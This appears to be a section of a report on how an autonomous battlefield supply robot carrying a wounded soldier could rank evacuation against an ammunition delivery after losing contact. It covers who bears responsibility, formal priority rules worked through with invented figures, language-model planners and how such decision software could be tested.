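| Approving authority | Answers for certifying the vehicle for this use | Answers for accepting unsupervised trips, but may say that no test covers every situation |

The two views differ most over the commander. Australian doctrine makes commanders accountable for what happens under their command, even if they didn't know about it or weren't at fault, and they stay accountable when they delegate. But this accountability mostly means accepting responsibility for the problem and correcting it. After a US raid in Yemen in 2017 killed civilians and an American serviceman, the head of US Central Command publicly accepted responsibility for the mission. This made clear whose mission it was, but not whether anyone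 had made a blameworthy decision.

For a commander to also be to blame, Devitt requires that they acted freely, understood the situation, were capable of making the decision and could reasonably foresee the consequences. If the manufacturer had wrongly said that the vehicle could handle forest tracks, a commander who chose the covered route would still have to answer for the death, but much of the blame would belong to the manufacturer. A commander who signed the directive without reading it would have a much weaker excuse.

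The cause of death therefore matters more than either theory suggests. If the commander knowingly put the delivery first and the casualty died because of the delay, the commander should have to justify that decision. If the order was sound but the software failed to respond to the casualty switch, investigators should examine the work of the designer and whoever tested the vehicle. If everything worked and a drone hit the vehicle anyway, perhaps nobody on the vehicle's side did anything wrong, though the commander would still owe the family an explanation.

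The operator is most likely to be blamed unfairly, because they were the last to touch the controls. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against systems in which a person must make a decision without enough time or information and then becomes the scapegoat. An operator who lost the link two minutes after the soldiers loaded the casualty may have had no chance to change the route.

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the running case as originally described, where perhaps nobody chose to put the delivery first. The commander set a deadline, the designer supplied a default, and the approving authority may have tested the vehicle only as a cargo carrier. Australian doctrine holds commanders responsible for the decisions they don't make as well as those they do. That is fair if the commander knew the vehicle might carry casualties and had a practical way to set its priorities. If the vehicle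 had no such setting, the designer and the approving authority should bear more of the blame, because they put a machine into service that would carry the wounded without giving anyone a way to indicate that they were on board.

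## How could the priorities be written for a machine?

A commander's written order covers only the situations its writer foresaw. In any other situation, the vehicle's software has to compare the remaining options numerically. Somebody has to estimate how likely each option is to kill the casualty and how likely it is to get the ammunition through, then decide how much added risk to the casualty is acceptable for a better chance of delivery. That decision is a moral one, but the estimates can change the answer just as much.

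### The running case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Assume that any hit on the vehicle kills the casualty. The casualty's overall chance of survival, S, is then:

S = (1 − h) × s

Here h is the chance of a hit and s is the casualty's chance of surviving if nothing hits the vehicle. M is the chance that the second position gets its ammunition in time, from this vehicle or by other means.

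| Option | h | s | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Covered route to the surgical team | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| (B) Open road to the surgical team | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| (C) Wait under cover | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| (D) Return to the casualty's unit | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| (E) Finish the delivery, then evacuate | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

M is above zero even under (A), because the vehicle might unload the casualty and go back out, or the commander might send an aerial drone instead.

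With these figures, (A) is better than (C) and (D) for both the casualty and the ammunition, so no sensible rule would lead to either (C) or (D). Waiting would look better if the link were likely to return within minutes. Among the remaining three options, improving the casualty's chances reduces the chance of delivering the ammunition.

### Four rules and their answers

Under a strict ranking, the robot compares the options on the more important aim and uses the other aim only to break a tie. It picks (A), which has the highest S, if the casualty comes first, and (E), which has the highest M, if the mission comes first.

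A weighted sum gives each option one score:

score = w × S + (1 − w) × M

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w gives the casualty more priority. Switching from (E) to (A) raises S by 0.235 and lowers M by 0.55. (A) therefore scores higher than (E) only if 0.235w is greater than 0.55(1 − w), which requires w to be above about 0.70.

The fourth rule sets a survival floor. It discards every option with an S below the floor and picks the remaining option with the highest M. With a floor of 0.50, (A), (B) and (C) remain, and the rule picks (B). Lowering the floor to 0.45 also keeps (E), which the rule then picks because its M is much higher than the others'.

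No weight gives (B) the highest score. At a weight of 0.70, (A) and (E) both score about 0.60 and (B) scores 0.54, and changing the weight in either direction widens the lead of one of them over (B). An engineer who chose a weighted sum because it was easy to program would have ruled out the open road without anyone discussing it.

Now suppose the casualty is stable, perhaps because the bleeding has stopped and a painkiller caused the unconsciousness. Their chance of surviving if nothing hits the vehicle rises to 0.90 under (A) and 0.82 under (E), so S becomes about 0.77 and 0.62. The other options would improve too, but we leave them unchanged for now.

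| Rule | Original casualty | Stable casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, casualty first | A | A |
| Strict ranking, mission first | E | E |
| Weighted sum | A if w is above about 0.70, otherwise E | A if w is above about 0.79, otherwise E |
| Survival floor of 0.50 | B | E |
| Survival floor of 0.45 | E | E |

The weighted sum and the 0.50 floor favour the delivery more. This is reasonable up to a point, since a stable casualty loses less by waiting. The results of the two strict rankings don't depend on how badly the casualty is hurt.

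### What each rule gets wrong

Under a strict ranking, any gain in the higher aim, however small, justifies any loss in the lower one. Suppose the stable casualty's chance of surviving a wait under cover, if nothing hits the vehicle, is 0.86. S is then 0.774 for (C) and 0.765 for (A). The casualty-first ranking switches to waiting, which halves the chance of a timely delivery and raises the casualty's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate a drone threat that precisely, so the rule would be responding to estimation error. The mission-first ranking has the same fault with worse results, because raising M from 0.85 to 0.86 would justify near-certain death for the casualty.

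An obvious fix, treating small differences as ties, can make the rule's rankings circular. For example, three options might have S and M of 0.70 and 0.30, 0.66 and 0.35, and 0.62 and 0.40. If the rule ignores differences in S below 0.05, the second option beats the first on M and the third beats the second on M, but the first beats the third on S. The vehicle's choice would then depend on the order in which its software compared them.

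Weights avoid both problems, but they obscure the relative value placed on the casualty's life. At a casualty weight of 0.70, a guaranteed delivery is worth 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43 per cent of a guaranteed rescue. At 0.79 it is worth about 27 per cent. Any rule that ever puts the delivery first implies some such value, so this is not a fault in itself. The danger is that an officer who would refuse to sign a statement containing the 43 per cent figure might approve "casualty weight: 0.7" without much thought.

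Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes US Army-funded research on a model called the Metric of Evil, which adds up the "evil" of each consequence of a battlefield action. Its developers asked experts to rate a set of test cases and adjusted the weights until the model agreed with them. The model could then identify the worse of two actions, but it gave the user no supporting evidence. A commander who used it would therefore be relying on how the experts weighed the consequences, without seeing those weights.

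A floor is much easier to explain, but a small change near it can switch the vehicle to a different option. Under (E), the original casualty's S is 0.4875, just below the 0.50 floor. If s for that option rose from 0.65 to 0.67, (E) would pass and the vehicle would switch to it from (B). A slight improvement in the casualty's condition would therefore cut their chance of survival from about 60 to 50 per cent. A floor of 0.60 would also exclude (B), whose exact figure is 0.598, although a staff officer reading the rounded figure in the table would expect it to pass.

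The rule gives no weight to extra safety above the floor. With a floor of 0.50, it selects (B) over (A), which lowers the casualty's chance of survival by 12 points to raise the chance of delivery by 10. A cap on the casualty's loss would prevent this. If the rule rejected any option with a survival chance more than 10 points below that of the safest option, it would select (A) for both casualties.

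The floor also needs a justification. One option is to set it at the chance the casualty would have had by staying with their unit, since loading people onto a robot should not normally leave them worse off. In the example, the 0.50 for s under (D) roughly estimates that chance. A floor of 0.50 narrowly excludes (E) for the original casualty.

### Do the soldiers waiting for the ammunition belong in the sum?

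So far M has treated the delivery as something valuable in itself, when its main purpose is to keep people alive and able to hold the position. Let L be the number of extra deaths to expect at the second position if the ammunition does not arrive in time. The rule could then use a general version of the earlier comparison of expected lives:

expected lives = S + L × M

Choosing (E) over (A) now saves 0.55 × L lives and loses 0.235, so (E) is better if L is above about 0.43. With six soldiers at the position, L reaches that level if each soldier's risk of death rises by about seven percentage points. For the stable casualty, a rise of four and a half points each would be enough.

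The argument for including these soldiers is that a rule that leaves them out gives their deaths no weight. But adding up risks in this way also lets small risks to several people outweigh a large risk to one helpless person. Soldiers holding a position can at least take cover and shoot back, while the casualty can do neither. Goodall raises a similar objection to cars that simply minimise damage. Such a car, choosing between two others, would hit the one with the better safety rating and so penalise its occupants for having bought a safer car.

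The soldiers at the second position could also be counted twice, because the weight w and the number L serve the same purpose. A weight of 0.70 is equivalent to an L of 0.43. If the commander already had those soldiers in mind when choosing the weight, adding them again would tilt the rule toward the delivery.

On balance, the decision should take into account the people waiting for the delivery, but a vehicle without a link should not estimate their danger itself. A commander can answer "how many people do you expect to lose without this load?" more sensibly than "what weight do you want?", and the software can convert the answer into a weight. If the commander has given no answer, the vehicle has no good grounds for putting the delivery first.

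### Rulebooks

Engineers of self-driving cars have worked on conflicts of this kind for years. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, and a score of zero means full compliance. For example, a speed rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car with a good reason to speed still does so as briefly as possible.

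The rulebook then partially orders the rules. One rule may rank above another, or two may rank equally or be incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car may have only bad outcomes to choose from and still has to take the least bad.

One test repeated the same scenario and changed only how the rulebook ranked collisions. According to the planner's data, two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more room to brake before hitting the vehicle there. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

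For the running case, a minimal rulebook would have one rule against losing the casualty and another against missing the delivery. If it leaves the two incomparable, it eliminates (C) and (D) but cannot choose among (A), (B) and (E), which shows what somebody still has to decide before the vehicle leaves. A planner eventually needs a complete order, and Censi and colleagues let developers add priorities until they have one. They also argue that the ranking of safety and liability should follow public debate and not be decided by engineers.

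An army whose supply robots start carrying people may want to add a rule about casualties to its tested cargo rulebook. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if it goes below all the others. Putting the casualty rule last would therefore guarantee unchanged behaviour, but would give the casualty the lowest priority. A casualty rule that matters has to go near the top, where it can alter almost any earlier decision, so the army would have to test the whole rulebook again.

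It may be simpler to keep two orders of priority and switch between them. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, groups driving rules into categories such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and changes the order of the categories with the situation. A casualty switch on a supply robot could change the order of its priorities in the same way.

The number of rules is another concern. The nuTonomy cars used about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. A supply robot at the front has no traffic law to follow, so it might need fewer, but 15 is already a lot for a commander to check in an afternoon.

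### Planning that breaks the least important rules

A rulebook ranks outcomes but does not find a route. Minimum-violation planning finds one by dividing the possible routes into segments and recording how far each segment breaks each rule. The planner keeps the routes that break the top rule least, then compares those on the second rule, and so on down the list. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this method with a formal language for requirements that apply over time. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes a search for routes when some aims cannot be ranked against each other.

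An evacuation robot's top rule might be to minimize the minutes spent in view of drones, and its second rule to minimize the minutes until surgery. A planner can add up both along a route. But because this ranking is also strict, the planner would accept a three-hour detour to spare the casualty one minute in view of drones.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way round this. Each rule gets a measure of risk and a threshold, and only the risk above the threshold counts:

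excess risk = the larger of (risk − threshold) and 0

Once options are safe enough under the top rule, extra safety no longer counts, and the robot chooses between them by the next rule. This is a more general form of the survival floor. It also avoids the circular rankings that tolerances can cause, because each option is compared with the same fixed threshold rather than with other options.

The excess-risk rule covers a case that a plain floor does not. If the commander demands a survival chance of 0.75, none of the five options qualifies for the original casualty, and a program that only discards options below the floor would have none left. Under the rule, (A) falls short by less than 0.03 and (E) by about 0.26, so the vehicle takes (A).

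Wongpiromsarn's example is a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement. Driving on at the same speed carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision. Slowing gently raises this to 1 per cent, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, though the impact would be slower. If the threshold allows a 0.1 per cent chance, the car drives on. Otherwise it brakes hard or moves over, depending on a second threshold for leaving its lane. Under other measures of risk, slowing gently is best. The physical situation is the same each time, so whoever sets the thresholds is effectively choosing the manoeuvre.

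A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), turns this into a planning algorithm and tests it in a simulation of a car merging onto a highway. The algorithm can stop at any time and return a plan with a guaranteed limit on how far it is from the best one. That would suit a cheap robot with a small computer. But the guarantee assumes that risk changes no faster than a known rate as the plan changes. This assumption could fail near the front, where a path one metre higher up a slope may bring the vehicle into full view of the enemy.

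### Verified ethical rankings

A commander may also want proof that the software follows the ranking. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built Ethan, a program for uncrewed aircraft that could be checked in this way. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a planner sends Ethan candidate plans labelled with the principles each would break. Ethan then ranks the plans by how many principles they break and how serious those are.

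Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the emergency-landing case, in which harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites using model checking, which explores every possible run of a program. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

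This is much stronger evidence than a few successful flights. However, the guarantee is only that the program picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the vehicle's map still places the surgical team where it was yesterday, a verified program will drive the casualty there and still meet the guarantee.

The labels cause a more serious problem in the running case, because they record whether a plan breaks a principle but not how badly. All five options put the casualty at some risk. If the planner labels all of them "endangers the casualty", the options tie on the most important principle. (A) is also labelled "delivery late" and (E) is not, so the program would choose to finish the delivery, with a proof that this was the least unethical plan available. Engineers could avoid this by using graded labels or by making "carries the casualty away from surgery" a separate violation,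 but the proof would not show them that either change was needed.

Dennis and Fisher describe a similar mistake in a simulated smart home, which their team programmed with the principle of double effect. Under this principle, a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed light to get out, but the program assigned a small negative value to having the lights on because they used electricity. Turning them on therefore counted as a bad means to a good end, and the program did not evacuate the house. Because the rules had looked simple enough for anyone to approve, Dennis and Fisher argue that approval by the people affected is not enough. They recommend also checking specific scenarios with a known right answer, such as "always evacuate in a fire".

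An evacuation robot could have its own list of such scenarios. In one, for example, it would never carry a casualty toward the second position without a current order to deliver first. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a design that lets engineers check the same decision-making code the robot will run, before the robot leaves and without slowing it down. *Formal Raising* (2026) goes further and applies ethical verification throughout a system's development, with priorities that users can configure and explanations of how the system resolved a conflict. Configurable priorities would suit commanders whose orders change every night, as long as each new configuration goes through the checks again.

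### Language models as planners

Few commanders will write a rulebook by hand, but a large language model could turn their spoken orders into plans, much as software does for the commander in the story by Hepworth and colleagues. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models have become very good at producing plans that work but are less reliable at producing safe ones.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on robot tasks with hidden dangers. In one task, the robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can complete the task by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on 0.4 per cent of the harder tasks, but produced dangerous plans on about 28 per cent.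 The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still included a danger in nearly one in five of its working plans.

Among 18 open models, planning ability rose with size from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, while awareness of danger ranged only from 38 to 57 per cent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers also withheld the list of dangers, whereas an army could state them in the order. But a commander who says "take the ammunition to the second position, then go to the surgeons" may not think to add that the robot is carrying a casualty. The resulting plan would be valid and follow the order, but it could kill the casualty.

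Model size matters because a large model usually runs on a server, which the vehicle cannot reach when its link is down. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a team of robots whose planner depends on an uplink to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025), ground robots completed 12 of 14 missions of 100 metres to a kilometre. The two failures came from lost communications and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, both of which are routine in Ukraine.

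Models small enough to run on board have been much weaker. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans from five small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The plans left out necessary steps, put steps in the wrong order and contained seven to ten unnecessary actions on average. Leaving out the step "unload the casualty" would be enough to ruin an evacuation.

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) got better results from small models by giving them written policies to follow. Their system turned orders for guarding a simulated checkpoint into robot tasks on an ordinary desktop processor. One model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on every command in about four seconds each. But the test included only ten commands, and other models sometimes carried out a command while breaking a policy.

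Two features of that design would worry an evacuation unit. The software gives the model only the three policies whose wording best matches the order, so an order about ammunition might not retrieve the policy on casualties. A second check then reviews the plan, but it uses the same model with different instructions, so it may well overlook the same things.

Spoken orders add their own errors. *CommandSwarm* (2026) translates speech in nine European languages into behaviour trees, which are branching lists of conditions and actions for robots. Its better speech translator took about four seconds per command. The software rejects trees that are incomplete or that call for actions the robots do not have, because a tree can look plausible and still be impossible to run. This check would still pass a well-formed tree with the wrong priority.

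A safer approach is to have the language model translate the instruction and let a program that people can check choose what to do. *TESS* (2026) works roughly this way, with a model that turns the task into a formal problem and a conventional search that solves it. Understanding the instruction was the easier part, since replacing the model's translation with a perfect one raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points, while a perfect simulation of what each action does raised it by 10.5.

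In the running case, the model could turn the commander's spoken order into a short list of rules before departure and read them back, so that the commander could correct them while the link still worked. The vehicle would then carry the approved list and a simple program to apply it. The model could not improvise after contact failed, even though improvisation may occasionally be what the casualty needed. That trade-off seems acceptable for now, given how often these models have overlooked dangers.

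### How well can a machine read a casualty?

Every rule above except the mission-first ranking depends on s, the casualty's chance of surviving the trip if nothing hits the vehicle. The vehicle in the running case has no medical sensors, so whoever loaded the casualty would have to estimate s. Adding sensors would help less than one might hope.

*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combined video from a small drone with readings from a chest strap that measures heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. The system is meant to help a medic judge casualties from a distance. It identified the right action 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent from video alone and 25.6 per cent from heart rate alone. Guessing among the six possible actions would score about 17 per cent.

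Healthy young cadets acted out those actions, which were crawling, running, limping, collapsing, and holding an injured arm or head. Real wounded soldiers' vital signs are hard to obtain ethically, so the researchers altered the cadets' readings to resemble those of intensive care patients. The system's errors were in the arm and head injuries. One version mistook an arm injury for a collapse, and another mistook a head injury for an arm injury. In an evacuation, the second mistake could make a patient who needs surgery within hours look like one who can wait.

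The test also seems to have been very small. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of one-seventh, and 85.7 per cent is six out of seven. If the test set had seven examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure would run from about 42 to nearly 100 per cent.

More sensors did not always help. The system scored 71.4 per cent using heart rate and posture, but adding breathing and movement lowered the score to 57.1 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the system is not ready for the battlefield and intend a person to make the final decision. In the running case, the robot has lost contact with that person. The casualty is also unconscious and strapped down, so a camera would have no limp or raised hand to recognise.

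Sensors can still be useful. A chest strap that detects breathing could show medics at the surgical team how long ago the casualty stopped breathing, and a clear drop in breathing might justify a faster route. But accuracy measured on people acting injured gives no basis for setting s to 0.65 instead of 0.67, and with a 0.50 floor, that difference determines whether the vehicle turns away from the surgeons.

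### Missing and outdated information

When a reading is uncertain, a program might reasonably use an average. Suppose the vehicle could be carrying either the original casualty or the stable one, and let p be the chance that the casualty is stable. The average S under (E) is 0.4875 + 0.1275p, which reaches the 0.50 floor when p is about 0.10, so a 10 per cent chance that the casualty is stable would be enough to send them to the second position.

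Applying the floor to the worse of the plausible conditions avoids this. (E) would then fail until something had ruled out the original condition, and a sensor with ATRACT's record could not do that. The drawback is that some stable casualties would block a delivery that would have done them little harm. A commander who thinks this is too cautious can still give a delivery-first order, but will at least have asked the people who loaded the casualty.

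Missing data needs explicit treatment, because software will otherwise fill the gap with something. The following defaults would all favour the delivery by accident:

| Information | Careless default | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate reads zero | The casualty is dead, so only the mission remains | Assume a loose sensor and a living casualty until a person checks |
| No new reading for an hour | The last reading, "stable", still holds | Treat the condition as unknown and plan for the worse one |
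| No estimate of the second position's need | The need is as urgent as the original deadline implied | Do not put the delivery first |
| No contact since a delivery-first order | The order stands until someone cancels it | Let the order lose force and then lapse |

The entries in the right-hand column all follow the same principle, that losing information should never make it easier for the vehicle to carry the casualty away from help. Otherwise, a strap that comes loose on rough ground would change the vehicle's destination.

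Time since the last contact can enter the calculation directly. Suppose the commander set a casualty weight of 0.65, at which (E) narrowly wins. Suppose also that the chance of the delivery still being useful halves every three hours without contact, because the position may have fallen back or received ammunition by air. After t hours, the score becomes:

score = 0.65 × S + 0.35 × M × 0.5^(t ÷ 3)

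If nothing else changes, (A) overtakes (E) after about one hour. The vehicle would start toward the second position and turn toward the surgeons if it had received no message by then. To avoid turning back just short of the position, its software would need to recalculate S and M from its current location instead of using the figures from when the link failed.

The surgical team's last report also goes out of date. This lowers S for (A), but usually lowers it at least as much for (E), which reaches the same team later. Storing a second medical point in advance would help more than refining the formula.

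Medical information goes out of date fastest. A serious head injury needs checking so often that "stable" is already doubtful 15 minutes after the soldiers last looked. The three-hour figure for the delivery is much more of a guess, and a busy sector might need one hour or six. Many commanders would probably find a cut-off time easier to judge than a decay curve, and it would give nearly the same result.

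## How could the priorities be tested?

Every rule for the running case contains guesses, such as how quickly an order goes out of date or how dangerous the open road is. Tests can correct some of these guesses and catch plain mistakes, like software that ignores the casualty switch. Researchers have tested whether ground robots can bring casualties out of a battle and whether software can imitate a medic's priorities. Nobody seems to have published a test of what a robot does when it has a casualty on board, an unfinished delivery and no link.

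### The Finnish experiment

*Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual battle fought in May and June 2024 by 470 people, most of them Finnish conscripts. They formed 11 groups of about 40, with half of each group attacking and half defending. Each group fought four skirmishes, swapping sides after two, for a total of 44. In each skirmish, an infantry platoon defended against a mechanised company with artillery.

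The defenders had three evacuation robots, modelled on a small experimental vehicle called the Laykka, just behind their line. One defender played a combat lifesaver, a regular soldier with extra medical training. The lifesaver found the casualty, brought them to an exchange point and loaded them onto a robot's stretcher. The robot then drove to a collection point about 500 metres behind the front.

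| Measure | Count | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots destroyed or damaged | 70 of 132 | 53% | 44 to 62% |
| Skirmishes with at least one evacuation attempt | 20 of 44 | 45% | 30 to 61% |
| Successful attempts, leaving out those that ran out of time | 22 of 27 | 81% | 62 to 94% |
| Successful attempts, counting those as successes | 29 of 34 | 85% | 69 to 95% |

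Enemy fire or equipment failure stopped five attempts, and seven were still under way when the skirmish reached its time limit. Halme and colleagues think it is fair to count those seven as successes because no enemy units were close by. Counting them as failures would give a success rate of 65 per cent.

A larger uncertainty is that the results cover only 34 of the 46 evacuations the defenders started. If the seven unfinished attempts are excluded, the success rate could be anywhere from 56 per cent, if all 12 missing attempts failed, to 87 per cent, if they all succeeded. The interval for the loss rate is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 132 robots as independent even though the three robots in each skirmish faced the same attack.

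Half the robots were lost, but four in five evacuations succeeded. These figures are compatible because the loss rate covers every robot over a whole battle, including robots that never carried anyone, while an evacuation exposed a robot only for a drive of a few hundred metres. The success rate is more relevant to a casualty already on board. Neither rate is comparable with the Ukrainian loss rates, which count losses per mission.

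In half of the experiment's skirmishes, the lifesavers believed that the robot drove itself. They gave it commands such as "follow me" or "wait" on a tablet, and a hidden officer steered it accordingly. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, and it is a sensible way to study how soldiers would work with a machine that nobody has built yet. But the experiment can't show how well software would do the job, because an officer made the robot's decisions.

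Contact never really ended either, because the organisers could revive the officer's simulated soldier after a death if any robots still worked. The simulation also left out drones and electronic warfare, two of the main dangers to a robot and its link in Ukraine. Its model of injuries was too crude for Halme and colleagues to measure survival or compare journey times. Each robot had one casualty and one place to go, so no one had to choose between a casualty and a delivery.

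One relevant finding is that a lifesaver probably couldn't steer a remote-controlled robot during a fight, so the robot needs a separate operator. Soldiers that busy are also unlikely to work through a menu of settings while loading a casualty, which is a good argument for a single switch.

In *Casualty Evacuation Process Comparison of Single Patient Evacuation With Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2025), Laine, Okkonen and colleagues used distances from the same experiment to estimate the cost of moving 100 casualties within an hour. Over one kilometre, this would take 17 robots travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, costing about $1 million, or five armoured vehicles costing $9 million. The calculation uses an arbitrary price of $60,000 per robot and assumes the enemy destroys none of them. Laine and colleagues want future simulations to include terrain, the intensity of the fighting, the chance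 of losing the vehicle and survival rates for different injuries. The simulations should also include lost contact and competing tasks.

### A test for the running case

A test of priorities has to create a conflict between making the delivery and helping the casualty. Testers could give the vehicle the commander's order described earlier, with its casualty switch and its one-hour limit on putting the delivery first, and then vary the conditions.

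| What the testers vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| When the link fails | Before loading; just after loading; halfway to the second position; 200 metres short of it; near the surgical team |
| Casualty | Stable; bleeding internally; head injury; condition unknown |
| Second position | Two days of ammunition; running low; under attack; need unknown |
| Threat | Quiet; drones over the open road; drones over both routes |
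| Delivery-first orders on board | None; one in force; one that has lapsed; two that contradict each other |
| Sensors | Correct; heart rate stuck at zero; last reading an hour old; position wrong by 300 metres |

These settings make 3,840 combinations (5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4). A simulation of the decision software could run all of them overnight. Field trials of three hours each would take more than 11,000 hours.

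The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems for the US military, suggests combinatorial testing for problems like this. In the simplest version, testers choose a small set of runs in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. About two dozen runs might be enough here. But some faults appear only when three conditions coincide, such as a link that fails just after the casualty is loaded, a lapsed order and a heart rate of zero. It would therefore make sense to run every combination in simulation and the smaller set in the field.

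Testers should check how the vehicle behaves just before and just after an order expires. If a delivery-first order expires at 02:00, they should check what the vehicle does at 01:59 and at 02:01. They should also repeat the test with the vehicle's clock set ten minutes slow, because that error would make it follow the order for ten minutes too long.

Finishing the delivery (E) has to be the correct answer in some trials. Otherwise a vehicle that ignored its orders and always drove to the surgeons would get a perfect score. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar warning about a vision system that seems to recognise stop signs but reacts to a shade of red.

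The developers should not see the final set of cases. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent set of test data that testers keep from developers. The set must include examples unlike the training data and may include erroneous inputs. An army could also withhold the cases when testing a simple program with no machine learning, since engineers who know the cases may fix the program's behavior only in those cases.

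Testers can find some faults without knowing which choice is right. They run a case, change one input, run it again and compare the vehicle's choices. This can catch violations of the earlier principle that losing information should never make the vehicle more likely to carry the casualty away from help.

### Scoring the choice and the outcome

Running each option once can make the worse one look better, because a casualty can die after a good choice or survive a bad one. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the casualty has a 72 per cent chance of survival if the robot takes the covered route (A) and a 49 per cent chance if it finishes the delivery first. If testers ran each option once and compared only the outcomes, the casualty would survive only on the covered route 37 per cent of the time and only on the delivery run 14 per cent of the time. The outcomes would be the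 same in the remaining comparisons, about half of the total.

Testers would need about 64 runs of each option to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need roughly 220 of each to distinguish the covered route from the open road (B), at 60 per cent. But they can see which option the vehicle chose from the log of a single run, and judge that choice by the information available to it at the time.

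It therefore helps to mark each run separately on the vehicle's choice, how well it carried out that choice and what happened to the casualty. If the vehicle chooses the covered route and follows it correctly but a drone hits it, the priorities may need no change, although a series of such hits would suggest that the estimate of the threat is too low. If it follows a lapsed order to the second position, the software has a serious fault, even if a medic happens to be visiting and the casualty lives.

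Some errors also matter more than others. Waiting seven minutes for the link instead of five is usually minor, but carrying a casualty toward the second position without a valid order is serious. One such trip among a hundred well-timed waits would barely affect an average score, so the test should have a separate limit for the worst errors.

The log needs to include the reasons for a choice. A vehicle might head for the surgeons only because a position error made the second position look unreachable. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends recording what the software perceives and how it decides, which can help testers tell a coding error from a weak algorithm or a faulty sensor, though it notes that such records may not make an AI component understandable. They probably would make a short list of rules understandable, since the program can store each option, its estimates and the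 rule that eliminated it.

### What each kind of test can show

No single method covers the whole problem.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which option the software picks in a very large number of cases | Whether real drones, mud and wounds behave like the model |
| Proof of the decision software | That the program follows its written priorities in every case the proof covers | Whether the priorities are right and the inputs are true |
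| The vehicle's own computer with simulated inputs | Whether it decides quickly enough | Whether the vehicle can drive the route it picks |
| Field trial with a dummy | Whether the vehicle detects the lost link, finds cover and reaches the surgeons | Whether a wounded person would have survived |
| Exercise with soldiers | Whether tired people set the switch and medics release the vehicle at the stop line | How they would act under real fire |
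| Live use | What happens to real casualties | What would have happened after a different choice |

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a trade-off in testing between completeness and accuracy. Fast simulation can cover trillions of scenarios because it simplifies them, while realistic tests are slow and expensive. The guidebook recommends alternating between the two. Testers use the simulation to find the conditions in which the vehicle's choice is hardest to predict, repeat those conditions in the field, and correct the simulation wherever the results disagree.

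Suppose the simulation assumes that the covered route takes 90 minutes, but a robot carrying a dummy needs three hours. The casualty's estimated chance of survival on that route would fall, and the open road might become the better choice. Testers would then have to rerun all 3,840 cases.

Dummies also allow much rougher trials. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, argues that safety policies for military tests should recognise that uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. A robot carrying a dummy can drive into craters, lose its link on a steep slope and take hits from practice munitions. Sensors in the dummy could record jolts and whether its head stayed tilted back. Such rough trials would be unacceptable with a volunteer on the stretcher, so the argument for relaxed rules applies only while nobody is on board.

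The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, an onboard monitor that takes over when the main software is about to do something unsafe. If the monitor has passed its tests, the army needs less evidence about everything else. An evacuation robot may have no safe state to fall back on, but its monitor could still enforce a narrow ban, such as the one on heading for the second position without a current order. Testers could check that one function thoroughly.

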